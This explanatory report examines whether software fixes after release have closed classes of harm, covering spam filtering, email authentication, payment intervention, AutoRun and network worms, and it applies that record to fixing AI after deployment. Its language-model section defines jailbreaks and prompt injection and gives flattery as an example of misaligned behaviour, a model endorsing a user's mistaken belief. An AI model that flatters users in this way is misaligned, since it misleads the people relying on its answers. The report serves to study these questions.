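# The track record of fixing software harms after deployment, and what it implies for misaligned AI

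## What would it mean to close a class of harm?

The makers of most software keep changing it after release, correcting faults, blocking new kinds of abuse and altering settings. For decades they have aimed such changes at whole kinds of harm: spam, malware (software written to damage or take over a computer), programming errors that let intruders in, recommendation systems that critics blame for steering people towards harmful material, and posts that break a platform's rules. Some forms of these harms have nearly vanished. Others persist at a level that depends on how much work goes into limiting them. This record bears on the debate over whether companies can release AI systems first and correct their bad behaviour later, as they have done with other software.

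It is not obvious what should count as success in that record, because fixes differ in how much continuing work they need. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 unwanted emails is worth having, but the senders keep sending and somebody has to keep updating the filter. Once a change leaves an infection with no way to spread, nobody has to keep responding to it.

### How software changes after release

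A patch is a change to software that somebody has already installed. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, counts new features as patches as well as corrections. The problem with patches is getting them onto the machines that need them. The maker can take months to write one after a flaw becomes public, and may never write one for a version it no longer supports. The owner of each machine then has to install it, and businesses often wait until they have tested the patch or reached a planned shutdown.

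*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced how long this can take, using reports of computer intrusions that the CERT Coordination Center collected from 1996 to 1999. One case was phf, a small directory program that came with two web servers and let an outsider run commands on the server by requesting a specially written web address. Jennifer Myers published the flaw in February 1996, and advisories explaining how to correct it followed within weeks. Intrusions did not rise significantly until August, after someone had automated the attack, and they continued until November 1998.

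Changing a product's default to a safer setting protects people who never open the settings menu. The *Overview*, joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies and foreign partners, calls a product "secure by default" if it is safe to use out of the box, with little or no configuration and no extra charge for security features.

Makers have the most control over software that runs on their own computers, such as webmail or a social network. With a server-side update, they can change the program once, and every user gets the new version at the next visit.

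A recall withdraws the product, or the faulty version of it, so users lose its useful functions along with the flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that only a patch, update or upgrade can remove a flaw completely while keeping the software's functions.

### One bug or the whole class

A harm class is a set of harms that share one cause or route, such as infections spread by USB sticks. An instance fix removes one bug, message or behaviour but leaves its cause in place. For example, an antivirus company can add one such infection to its list of known malware, but the next infection on a stick may still get through. A class fix makes every harm in the class impossible or nearly so. The maker of an operating system comes closer to this by stopping computers from automatically running programs from USB sticks.

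In the essay *Categorically Unsafe Software*, CISA advisers Lord, Cable and Zabierek distinguish between a programmer asking "How can I fix this one defect?" and asking "How can I prevent all similar defects?" Drawing on a Google white paper, they argue that recurring mistakes come from the tools and practices a company gives its programmers, so better training may prevent fewer of them than better tools would.

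Software makers can have a class fix available and not use it. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a set of voluntary commitments for software makers, the vast majority of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit belong to classes that makers can often prevent at scale. Lord and colleagues add that ways to prevent most of the common classes have been known for years or even decades.

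How broadly a class of harm is defined can determine in advance whether it counts as closed. Infections by one particular worm will usually end, if only because the machines it attacks go out of use, but malware as a whole has not ended and perhaps never will. A sensible class is one that a single change could plausibly remove, and anyone judging a fix should define the class before looking at the numbers.

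### Closed and contained

A class of harm is closed when the harm has fallen close to zero and stays there without requiring more and more effort. It is contained when ongoing work keeps the harm low and the harm would return if that work stopped.

Public health has a similar vocabulary. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes a hierarchy of control, elimination, eradication and extinction. Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level. Elimination means no cases in a defined region, and eradication means none anywhere, permanently. Health services can stop their routine measures only after eradication, because a country that has eliminated a disease still has to work to keep it out. By that standard, a harm that no longer occurs is still merely contained if it takes continued work to prevent.

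Software harms are seldom eradicated, since someone at least has to keep the fix in the code. It matters more whether the effort has to keep growing. It often does when the defender faces an adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes method in response to a defence. For example, a spammer whose message is blocked rewrites it. By contrast, a programming error stays the same until someone corrects it, although the intruder who was using it may look for another.

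### Attempts, exposures and damage

Claims of success tend to rest on whichever number is easiest to get, and people often conflate attempts, exposures and damage. Attempts are what the source of the harm does, such as sending emails, launching attacks or uploading forbidden posts. Exposures are the times an attempt reaches a person or a working system. Prevalence, the percentage of all content views that are of violating content, measures exposure. Damage is the resulting loss, such as a hijacked computer or an emptied bank account.

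Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2013 includes one measure close to attempts and another close to damage. In an average quarter, about 17% of the computers running Microsoft's security products encountered malware, which the products usually blocked. A separate tool removed malware from about 0.6% of the computers it ran on. That is roughly 28 computers encountering malware for each one disinfected. The ratio is imprecise because the two tools ran on different sets of machines, and the removal tool looked for 203 families of malware while the security products looked for tens of thousands.

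The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In Denmark the infection rate fell by 75% between the third and fourth quarters of 2012, while the encounter rate rose slightly. Someone with only the infection figures might have thought that the attackers had given up. (The removal tool's narrow coverage is a reason for caution here too: in the second quarter of 2013 it addressed only one of the ten families that Danish computers met most often.)

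All the supported versions of Windows encountered malware at broadly similar rates, between 12 and 20%, yet Windows XP had an infection rate six times that of the much newer Windows 8 (Meisner, 2013, *New Cybersecurity report now available from Microsoft*).

Damage is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to count. Arbaugh and colleagues noted that most organisations do not want to report break-ins and that experienced intruders cover their tracks. Analysts therefore count attempts or exposures instead. A fall in exposures is good for users, but if a filter caused it, the attempts are continuing and would reach users again without the filter.

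### When the harm moves

Displacement happens when attackers or users move to another route after a fix. Total harm then falls by less than the harm on the fixed route, and the difference can be large. Suppose criminals have two routes into a company's computers, A and B, and the company fixes route A.

| | Attacks before the fix | Attacks after the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1,000 | 100 | −90% |
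| Route B | 50 | 700 | +1,300% |
| Total | 1,050 | 800 | −24% |

The engineers who fixed route A can truthfully report that they have closed 90% of it. But the company as a whole suffers only 24% fewer attacks, because the 650 extra attacks on route B offset 72% of the 900 that disappeared from route A.

This arithmetic is right only if the fix caused the whole rise on route B. If route B would have reached 400 attacks anyway, the total without the fix would have been 1,400, so the fix prevented 600 attacks, or 43% of that total. A before-and-after comparison therefore understates a fix's effect when crime is growing and overstates it when crime is shrinking.

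Counting attacks also leaves out their severity. If an attack on route B does twice the damage of an attack on route A, total damage rises by 36% after the fix. If an attack on route B does half the damage, the total falls by 56%.

Displacement is worth looking for in every case, but it does not always happen. Criminologists who examined 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects saw displacement in 26% of their observations, and in 27% they saw a drop in crime that the project had not targeted. Some offenders stop when they lose an easy opportunity. Online attackers may move on faster than burglars because they do not have to travel or learn new streets, so these figures are a weak guide to software.

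### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to spam, a type of malware or a type of harmful post. Did the harm fall close to zero? Did it stay there without a growing effort to keep it down? Did equal harm appear elsewhere?

"Close to zero" has no exact threshold. Arbaugh and colleagues used a similar standard for single flaws, writing that a vulnerability dies when the number of systems it can exploit "shrinks to insignificance". They noted that this can happen because administrators patch or retire the machines at risk, or because attackers lose interest, sometimes only for a while. A harm that ends because the affected machines were retired has closed, but it is little evidence that fixes work, so the cause of a decline matters as much as the decline itself.

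We can tell whether a harm has stayed low only by measuring it over time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) tracked the effects of an international police operation against websites that rent out floods of traffic for knocking other sites offline. The first wave eliminated half of the services the police targeted, but attack volume recovered in about six weeks. Measurements that stopped after a month would have made the operation look successful. Although this was law enforcement and not a technical fix, the same lesson about timing applies to technical fixes.

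Closing a class of harm, by any reasonable definition, can leave people no safer if the harm moves elsewhere, so we also need to ask about harm outside that class. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Studies 10 Years Of Malware And Threats* describes a review of ten years of Microsoft's data, which found that worms had nearly disappeared while malware that relies on tricking the user kept surging.

### The harms that nobody studies

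Researchers study the harms that persist. When a harm closes, reports stop, the people who worked on it move on, and a decade later few remember the problem. A list of famous cases therefore understates how often fixes succeed.

*Windows of Vulnerability* shows how the bias arises. The study counted the incidents for every vulnerability known to the CERT Coordination Center and selected the three with the highest counts. This was a reasonable way to get enough data, but it excluded flaws that a prompt patch had stopped before they caused many incidents. The finding that intrusions continue long after a patch exists therefore describes the worst cases and may not describe the typical one.

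A fairer method is to choose a list of flaws early and track them over time. Lord and colleagues come close to this by comparing two documents from the research organisation MITRE. Most of the 13 kinds of flaw that MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 were still present "in one form or another" in its 2023 analysis. This is better evidence of persistence than any single notorious case, but the 2007 list contained flaws that were already notorious, and a kind of flaw can remain present while becoming much rarer.

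A smaller bias works in the other direction, because some harms that look closed may only have stopped being reported. Arbaugh and colleagues warned that administrators grow tired of an old vulnerability and stop reporting it, which lowers its count whether or not the intrusions have stopped. There is no full list of closed harms, so nobody knows how large either bias is, and the share of successes among well-known cases should not be read as a success rate.

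### Language models and their release

A language model is an AI program, trained on large amounts of text, that performs tasks such as answering questions or translating. Engineers write ordinary software as instructions, but a language model's behaviour comes from training, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to improve its outputs.

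Developers can't fix a model's unwanted behavior by correcting faulty lines of code, as programmers usually can with a bug. They usually fine-tune the model instead, which means training the finished model on more data, such as examples of better answers. They can also leave the weights alone and add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs.

How far a fix reaches depends on how the model is released. Users of a hosted model send requests to computers that the developer or another company controls, so the host can roll out a fix to everyone, as a webmail company can. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, and copies run outside its control. Bengio and colleagues note that sites which distribute models can remove one, and that this hinders casual misusers, but no one can recall the copies that people have already saved.

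*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. An improved version helps only if the businesses that built on the old one choose to adopt it. Those businesses can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even on harmless data.

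Unwanted behaviour in a language model can come from outside or from the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows that text as an instruction. Both need someone to supply the input. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a model's training produced but its developer did not want. Flattery is a mild example. A model may endorse an ordinary user's mistaken belief because its training favoured agreeable answers, even when the user asked a straightforward question.

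## Did filtering and authentication end email spam?

Spam is unwanted bulk email, most of it advertising. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted person or company to get passwords or money. Engineers have worked against both since the 1990s, and most users of large email services now see little of either. But the senders have kept adapting to each new defence, and some of the costliest fraud now uses few messages and can pass every technical check.

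### Why anyone could send as anyone

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a protocol from 1982, when the network mainly linked universities and research laboratories. The sending server gives a return address and a recipient, then transmits the message, which has its own "From" line that the reader sees. The original protocol has no step for checking the return address or the "From" line, so a stranger could put a bank's name in both.

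Sending spam is also so cheap that a spammer can stay in business with a tiny response rate. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control, and made some of its drug advertisements point to an imitation pharmacy of their own. Nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases. A spammer who loses 90% of deliveries to a filter can make up for it by sending ten times as many messages, which costs little on a botnet.

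Engineers added defences to SMTP, the existing email protocol, instead of replacing it. A new protocol that required proof of identity might have prevented forgery, but by the time spam became a serious problem, a huge number of servers ran SMTP. Any server that refused SMTP mail would have been unable to receive messages from them.

### Filters, blacklists and CAPTCHAs

The first filters searched for phrases on a hand-written list. In the early 2000s many providers moved to filters that learn from examples by counting how often each word occurs in mail that users have marked as spam and in mail they have kept. If "viagra" appears in 5% of spam and 0.01% of other mail, finding it multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 500. The filter does the same for the other words and blocks the message if the combined odds pass a threshold.

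Spammers responded with misspellings such as "V1agra", which the filter had no counts for. They also padded messages with innocent words, which lowered the estimated odds of spam, or put the sales pitch in a picture. Each trick works until users have reported enough examples of it, so the filter constantly needs new reports.

Email providers share blacklists of the network addresses that spam comes from and refuse connections from them, regardless of the message's text. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) describes how blacklists, together with a campaign to shut down badly configured servers that relayed anybody's mail, pushed spammers towards botnets. A botnet of 100,000 home computers gives its operator 100,000 addresses, many of which have never sent spam before.

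Defenders then went after the botnets. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order and disconnected the servers that controlled Rustock, one of the largest. Rao and Reiley, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), report that the takedown coincided with a fall of about one-third in spam worldwide. That is a large drop for a single action, although the evidence that the takedown caused it is mainly the timing. The takedown also left other botnets running and didn't prevent anyone from building new ones.

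Spammers could also send from free webmail accounts, because other providers couldn't block a service like Gmail without losing legitimate mail. To stop programs from opening accounts in bulk, webmail companies added CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could read and software at the time could not. Spammers hired people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found that the price of solving a thousand puzzles fell from about $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009. At a tenth of a cent per puzzle, CAPTCHAs deter only spammers for whom an account is worth less than that.

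Phishers now use CAPTCHAs themselves to hide fraudulent pages from automated security scanners. Microsoft (2026) detected nearly 12 million such phishing attacks in March 2026 and 2.2 million in June.

### What a 99.9% filter lets through

Google says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If 15 billion is 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through each day. Gmail has well over a billion users, so that is fewer than two messages a day for every hundred users, which is hardly a nuisance for most people.

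But the number delivered depends on how much people send as well as on how good the filter is.

| Unwanted messages sent per day | Share the filter catches | Delivered per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 99% | 150 million |
| 15 billion | 99.9% | 15 million |
| 30 billion | 99.9% | 30 million |
| 30 billion | 99.95% | 15 million |

Filtering only contains spam, because if spammers double their output, filters have to halve the share they miss just to keep the amount reaching users from rising.

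The messages that get through are also the ones that looked most like ordinary mail, either by luck or because somebody tested them against filters first. So 15 million missed messages could do much more harm than 15 million randomly chosen blocked messages would if delivered.

### Proving who sent a message

Several layers of authentication address the original gap in SMTP. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the message against the list. However, SPF checks the return address, which most readers never see. With DKIM, the sender's server attaches a digital signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the domain publishes. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

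A fraudster could pass both SPF and DKIM with his own domain and still put a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC prevents this by requiring the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. It also lets a domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

If a domain's owner uses DMARC to request rejection of unauthenticated mail and the receiver complies, outsiders can no longer forge that exact domain. DMARC therefore comes close to eliminating this narrow class of harm. Its weakness was adoption, because a domain's owner had to do the work while much of the benefit went to other people. In February 2024 Google made authentication a condition of delivery for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and it later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated mail. A dominant provider can thus achieve a lot by changing its rules, but spam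 didn't necessarily fall by 65%, since some of the drop must have come from legitimate companies setting up their authentication records.

Authentication establishes which domain sent a message, but criminals can own domains too. On 1 June 2026 somebody sent fraudulent requests to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Some of the messages impersonated chief executives and asked staff to redirect salary payments to a new bank account. According to Microsoft, the messages passed SPF and DKIM because the sender used a Slovak domain with DKIM set up properly and an ordinary Amazon mailing service. The messages contained no links or attachments for a scanner to examine. Replies went to mailboxes at lookalike domains such as j-gmails.com.

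Fraudsters can also rely on the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address. Some filters look for executives' names there. Fortra, a security company that contributes to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), saw a significant increase in scammers who swap the display name and the subject line, presumably to get around such filters. (APWG, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, is an industry association.)

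Even simple forgery still works where customers have switched off the protection. Microsoft recorded about 129 million malicious messages in the third quarter of 2026 that forged the domains of business services such as DocuSign, according to THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026). Some reached inboxes even though they had failed authentication and Microsoft had identified them as threats. In September, customers' exceptions applied to 63% of the messages with a recorded outcome. Companies create these exceptions so that real invoices and contracts don't get lost, but they can also let forged messages through.

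### Going after the payments

All these defences act on the message. Levchenko and colleagues asked whether another part of the spam business would be harder for spammers to replace. Between August and October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam, using seven outside feeds and copies of botnet software they ran themselves. Their programs visited the sites and grouped them by the sales organisation behind them. The team then placed more than 100 orders for drugs, herbal remedies, replica goods and software, and traced the bank that received the money for 76 of them.

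Banks were a better target than more obvious ones such as domain registrars and web hosts. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and opening a new account involved checks and delay. A single registrar, a company that sells domain names, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could choose from about 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Web hosting was even easier to replace.

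The researchers could not buy from every site, so the 95% figure assumes that all sites selling the same brand used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions. The researchers also identified a bottleneck but did not test what would happen if someone restricted it.

This was tested soon afterwards, when Visa tightened its rules in 2011 and owners of drug and software brands began making undercover purchases and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that took the money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales organisations, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. The researchers completed 429 purchases over two years and compared the results with the dates of complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

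Losing a bank account hurt a seller more than losing a domain, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue as insurance. A seller who had to leave a bank could forfeit more than $1 million. After a software seller's account was discontinued, the researchers could make no further purchase in 38% of cases with a complaint and 18% of cases without one. For drug sellers, the figures were 13% with a complaint and 18% without. The percentages for accounts with complaints are rough, since they come from only 16 software accounts and 32 drug accounts, but complaints seem to have mostly forced drug sellers to change banks rather than put them out of business.

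McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to the persistence of one software manufacturer, which pursued every seller and then every new account each seller opened. In late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum for the counterfeit software trade, which called its products "OEM", wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". The manufacturer was also somewhat lucky, because at about the same time a banking crisis hit a Latvian bank that several of these sellers used.

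The surviving sellers adapted. Two software sellers stopped offering the products of the manufacturer that had complained, which left it with no grounds to do so again. Drug sellers replaced brand-name pills with generics and disguised their transactions as purchases of groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 nearly 90% of drug transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one. Some sellers demanded photo identification to keep investigators out, which also drove away customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

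Payment intervention therefore made spam less profitable for the people behind it, which filters could not do. It worked because ordinary shoppers wanted to pay by card, and sellers could not keep their businesses going with the alternatives they tried, including PayPal and Bitcoin. Much of today's email fraud doesn't involve a shop. APWG reports that in the second quarter of 2026, criminals asked for gift cards in 54% of scams where they impersonated a colleague or supplier, and for a wire transfer in 17%. These scams don't need a merchant account, so cutting off card processing, the bottleneck in 2010, does little to stop them.

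### How much people send now

Rao and Reiley put spam at 88% of all email in 2010. The security company Kaspersky (2026) measured 44.99% for 2025. The figures come from different sources with different customers, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

The percentages understate how far spam fell relative to legitimate mail. At 88% there are about 7.3 spam messages for every legitimate one, and at 45% there are about 0.8, a ninefold fall. Some of that may come from growth in legitimate mail, such as receipts and newsletters. If legitimate mail doubled over those 15 years, spam still fell by about 78%. It is unclear how much of the decline came from filters, botnet takedowns, payment intervention or the appeal of advertising on social media.

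Phishing has not followed the same trend. APWG (2026) counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025, slightly more than the 3.76 million in 2024. It counts each distinct fraudulent website as one attack, however many emails advertise it. In the second quarter of 2026 it counted 1,069,681 attacks, up 10% from the first quarter but below the 1,130,393 of a year earlier. June had the highest monthly total since April 2023. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, a separate series, shows that phishing reports rose 43% between the three months to April 2026 and the three months to July.

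APWG's count of phishing attacks depends partly on people forwarding phishing emails, and some mail systems now block the forwarded copies because they recognise them as harmful. Better filtering can therefore lower the count even if attackers change nothing.

THE Journal reports that Microsoft, which counts messages rather than websites, detected 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026 and 7.3 billion in the third, but that September's figure was 41% higher than August's. These figures mostly measure phishing attempts rather than people's exposure to them.

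Microsoft's figures also cover a more recent takedown than Rustock's. In March 2026 its Digital Crimes Unit led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools. Email linked to the service fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and Microsoft saw no single replacement of comparable size. This drop has already lasted longer than the one described in *Assessing the Aftermath*, where the attack-for-hire market recovered within about six weeks of a police operation. But Tycoon2FA had accounted for only about 0.6% of the 2.5 billion phishing emails Microsoft was detecting each month, so even closing it completely would barely have changed the total.

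Attacks through other channels are growing. By the end of June 2026, malicious calls through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling program, were nearly ten times as common as in mid-2025. Phishing by text message rose by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to APWG. Criminals seem to be adding these channels to email rather than replacing it, because the counts of email phishing have held up. The Teams calls are still rare, at about 141,000 in the third quarter, although a live conversation with a fake help desk is probably far more persuasive than an email.

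### What the defences cost

Spam is unusually wasteful for a crime. Rao and Reiley estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue. Much of the cost was the time people spent on unwanted messages and the money companies spent on servers and anti-spam products. The cost would have been higher without filters, but it includes the filters themselves and recurs every year.

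Filters also block mail that people want. If Gmail's incoming mail had the proportions that Kaspersky measured, about 18 billion legitimate messages would arrive each day alongside the 15 billion unwanted ones. A filter that misjudged one legitimate message in 10,000 would hide 1.8 million of them each day. A lower threshold for blocking mail catches more spam but loses more real mail, so no provider can simply push the catch rate to 100%. The exceptions that let forged DocuSign messages through were one response to this problem.

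Spam defenses have also helped concentrate email in a few companies, a less visible drawback. Anyone can still run a mail server, as in 1982, but large providers distrust servers with no history, and operators must keep up with those providers' rules to get messages delivered. Large providers also have more user reports to train filters on, which improves their service and attracts more users. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) documented the dominant and growing role of a handful of mail providers over four years. Convenience and price also contributed to this concentration. But it has made enforcement easier, since Google could not have imposed its 2024 rules on the world's bulk senders if it had handled only 2% of the world's mail.

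### Exposures fell and losses did not

Judged by exposures, spam is contained but not closed. Someone with a well-filtered account sees a tiny fraction of what people send.

The record is much worse when judged by damage. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received reports of $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. That was 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Losses were about $1 billion in 2015, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Complaints rose from 288,000 to more than 1 million over the decade, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $3,500 to about $20,700, before adjusting for inflation.

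Most of this money can't be blamed on email. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion, and many of them start on social media or in a chat program. People may also have become more willing to report losses, though many victims still tell nobody. IC3 linked about $893 million, around 4% of the total, to AI in 2025, the first year its report had a section on AI, but victims will often not know whether a scammer used it.

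Business email compromise gives a cleaner measure. In this fraud, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier, or takes over that person's account, and asks for a payment. Reported losses were about $3 billion in 2025, and IC3 (2026) lists 24,768 complaints, which makes about $121,000 each. Phishing and spoofing drew far more complaints, 191,561, but did not make the list of the ten costliest crimes, which puts their losses below $282 million, or less than $1,500 per complaint. (A stolen password can lead to a larger theft that the FBI counts under another heading, so phishing's true share is higher.)

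The costliest messages are a small fraction of email traffic. Microsoft detected 3.9 million attempts at business email compromise in June 2026, compared with 2.4 billion phishing emails. About nine in ten of the opening messages in these attempts that quarter were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?". These messages contain no suspicious words or links, and they also pass authentication if they come from a properly configured domain. A filter can therefore stop nearly all unwanted email by volume and still miss much of the email that causes the losses.

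Without filters the losses would surely have been larger, but nobody can say by how much. Some of the protection now comes after a fraudulent email has persuaded someone to send money. In 2025 an IC3 team tried to stop transfers in 3,900 cases involving more than $1.1 billion, and it froze $679 million before the criminals could collect it.

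## Which kinds of malware have died out, and what replaced them?

Malware can reach a computer by email, on a USB stick, through a network connection, or inside a program that the user chose to install. If we count each route as a separate class of harm, some classes have nearly disappeared, even though malware as a whole has not.

Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, estimated what share of malware infections came through each route in the first half of 2011. They looked up how the 27 malware families that Microsoft's removal tool found most often spread. They couldn't tell how any particular computer had been infected, so they divided each family's count equally among its known routes. For example, 100 infections with Conficker, a worm with four routes, counted as 25 for each. By this rough method, 45% of infections needed the user to do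 something, such as installing a fake program, and 43% came through the Windows feature AutoRun. Attacks on programming errors made up about 6%, and macros in Office documents 0.3%.

Microsoft changed default settings to block three of the routes malware used: unrequested network connections in 2004, AutoRun on USB sticks in 2011 and Office macros in 2022.

### Detecting one sample at a time

The older defence against malware is the signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies a known malicious file. An antivirus company obtains a sample, writes a signature for it and sends the signature to its customers, whose computers then block the file.

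A criminal can run new malware through antivirus programs before releasing it and alter the file until none of them recognises it. Tools called packers automate this by compressing or encrypting a program, which changes its bytes but not what it does. IBM (2024) found one common type of packer or similar disguise in more than 60% of the malicious programs it saw in spam in 2023. Many antivirus products now also monitor how a program behaves, which is harder to disguise, but criminals can test against that too.

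A signature is an instance fix, so antivirus companies have to keep writing new ones as long as criminals keep producing new files.

### USB sticks that started programs by themselves

Windows used to check each newly connected disk for a file named autorun.inf, which could specify a program to start. This was convenient for CDs, because the installer opened as soon as the disc went in. But a worm, which is malware that copies itself from computer to computer, could put itself and an autorun.inf file on a USB stick and infect the next computer the stick was plugged into. Some versions of Windows showed a menu first, so some worms added a menu entry labeled "Open folder to view files" that started the worm.

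Schouwenberg (2009) reported in *To run or not to run?* that malware of this kind increased hugely in 2008, and compared it to the viruses that spread on floppy disks about 15 years earlier.

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7 would no longer offer to run programs from USB sticks. That November it released the same change for older versions of Windows, but owners had to find and download it themselves. In February 2011 it began distributing the change through Windows Update, and more than 500 million computers installed it within months.

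Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011 the removal tool was finding 59% fewer AutoRun infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Windows Vista. Infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010 and had fallen to a little over 400,000 by May 2011, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*. The peak came seven months after Microsoft published the fix as an optional download, and the fix made a large difference only once it reached people who had never looked for it.

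These figures count every infection by a family that used AutoRun, including infections that spread by other routes. Conficker, for example, could still guess passwords or exploit an old flaw. If infections by other routes rose, the 59% and 74% declines are net of that rise, and infections through AutoRun alone probably fell by more.

### Did the update cause the fall?

Windows 7 can serve as a comparison because it already had the safer setting, so the February 2011 update did not change it. Faulhaber and colleagues tracked Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun. Removals per 1,000 scans fell by 2.7 on Windows XP and by 1.3 and 2.2 on two versions of Vista, but by only 0.1 on Windows 7. This difference is not decisive on its own, because Windows 7 computers probably had fewer Rimecud infections to begin with. However, the overall infection rate on Windows 7 rose in the second quarter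 of 2011, while the rates on XP and Vista fell. Several other worms and viruses were spreading on all three systems at the time, so the update seems to have lowered infection rates that would otherwise have risen.

Another comparison, with XP Service Pack 2, is harder to interpret. Microsoft no longer supported that old version and did not update it, and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported little change in its infections. This seems to be further evidence that the update worked, but infections on the old version should have fallen too, because fewer infected computers should have meant fewer infected USB sticks.

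Computers that already ran Microsoft's antivirus products also seemed to benefit indirectly. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports that attempts to infect them dropped straight after the update, which a Microsoft manager likened to reducing "secondhand smoke". Microsoft (2011) reported that detections by the antivirus products it sold to businesses fell by about 80% between February and May.

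Yet the number of computers that encountered these worms hardly changed. Microsoft's products detected worms in its general AutoRun category on 3.72 million computers in the first quarter of 2011 and 3.68 million in the second. Both findings can be true if the typical computer still encountered infected USB sticks, but much less often than before.

The worms did not disappear quickly either. In the first half of 2012, the same category was still the most common malware on Windows computers, with a share of 11.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7*. A worm detected on a USB stick would not necessarily have been able to run, but one disguised as a folder could still run if someone opened it.

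Several families of AutoRun worms adopted a substitute, a Windows flaw that let a specially made shortcut file run malware as soon as its icon appeared on the screen. Researchers had discovered the flaw in mid-2010 and Microsoft patched it that August, but detections still rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, just after the AutoRun update. Infection rates on XP and Vista fell overall, so displacement offset only part of the gain in those months. *Windows 7 Malware Infection Rates Soar* (Schwartz, 2012) reported that infections on XP were increasing again by the first half of 2012.

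Worms that spread through AutoRun on USB sticks have nearly died out. A Windows update disabled AutoRun for USB sticks and did not need revising for each new worm. The older computers that lacked the update have gradually gone out of use.

### Network worms and the default firewall

A network worm can spread without a USB stick or a careless user. It connects to a program that accepts requests from other computers, such as the part of Windows that shares files, and exploits a flaw to run its own code there. The newly infected computer then searches for others to infect. Blaster in 2003 and Sasser in 2004 both spread between Windows computers this way.

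Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default until Service Pack 2, a large update released in August 2004. The firewall blocks unsolicited incoming connections, so a worm can't reach an unpatched program. Home routers have a similar effect.

Seltzer (2006) argued in *The End of the Worm Era* that Sasser, two years earlier, had been the last of the great network worms. Researchers had since found several flaws of the same kind, and criminals had written malware for all of them, but none had caused a large outbreak. Seltzer also cited data from Microsoft's removal tool. In March 2006, 3% of its disinfections were on computers with Service Pack 2 and 63% were on older versions of XP. If the two groups had the same infection rate, the older versions would have been 21 times as common, which is implausible because nearly all new computers had been shipping with Service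 Pack 2 for some time. Newer computers may also have been infected less often because their owners were more careful or because they had been in use for less time.

The claim was premature, because Conficker appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of computers through a network flaw that Microsoft had patched that October. In the second quarter of 2011 it was still the most common malware family on business computers, found on 15.8% of those that reported any malware. Businesses were more exposed than homes because their computers often have to accept connections from each other, for example to share folders. Conficker could get into a company's network on a USB stick, and a firewall at the network's edge does not stop a worm from spreading inside it.

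WannaCry exposed the same weakness in 2017. It was both a network worm and ransomware, encrypting the files on each computer and demanding payment to unlock them. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak began on 12 May. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It slowed only when a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage, which made most copies stop.

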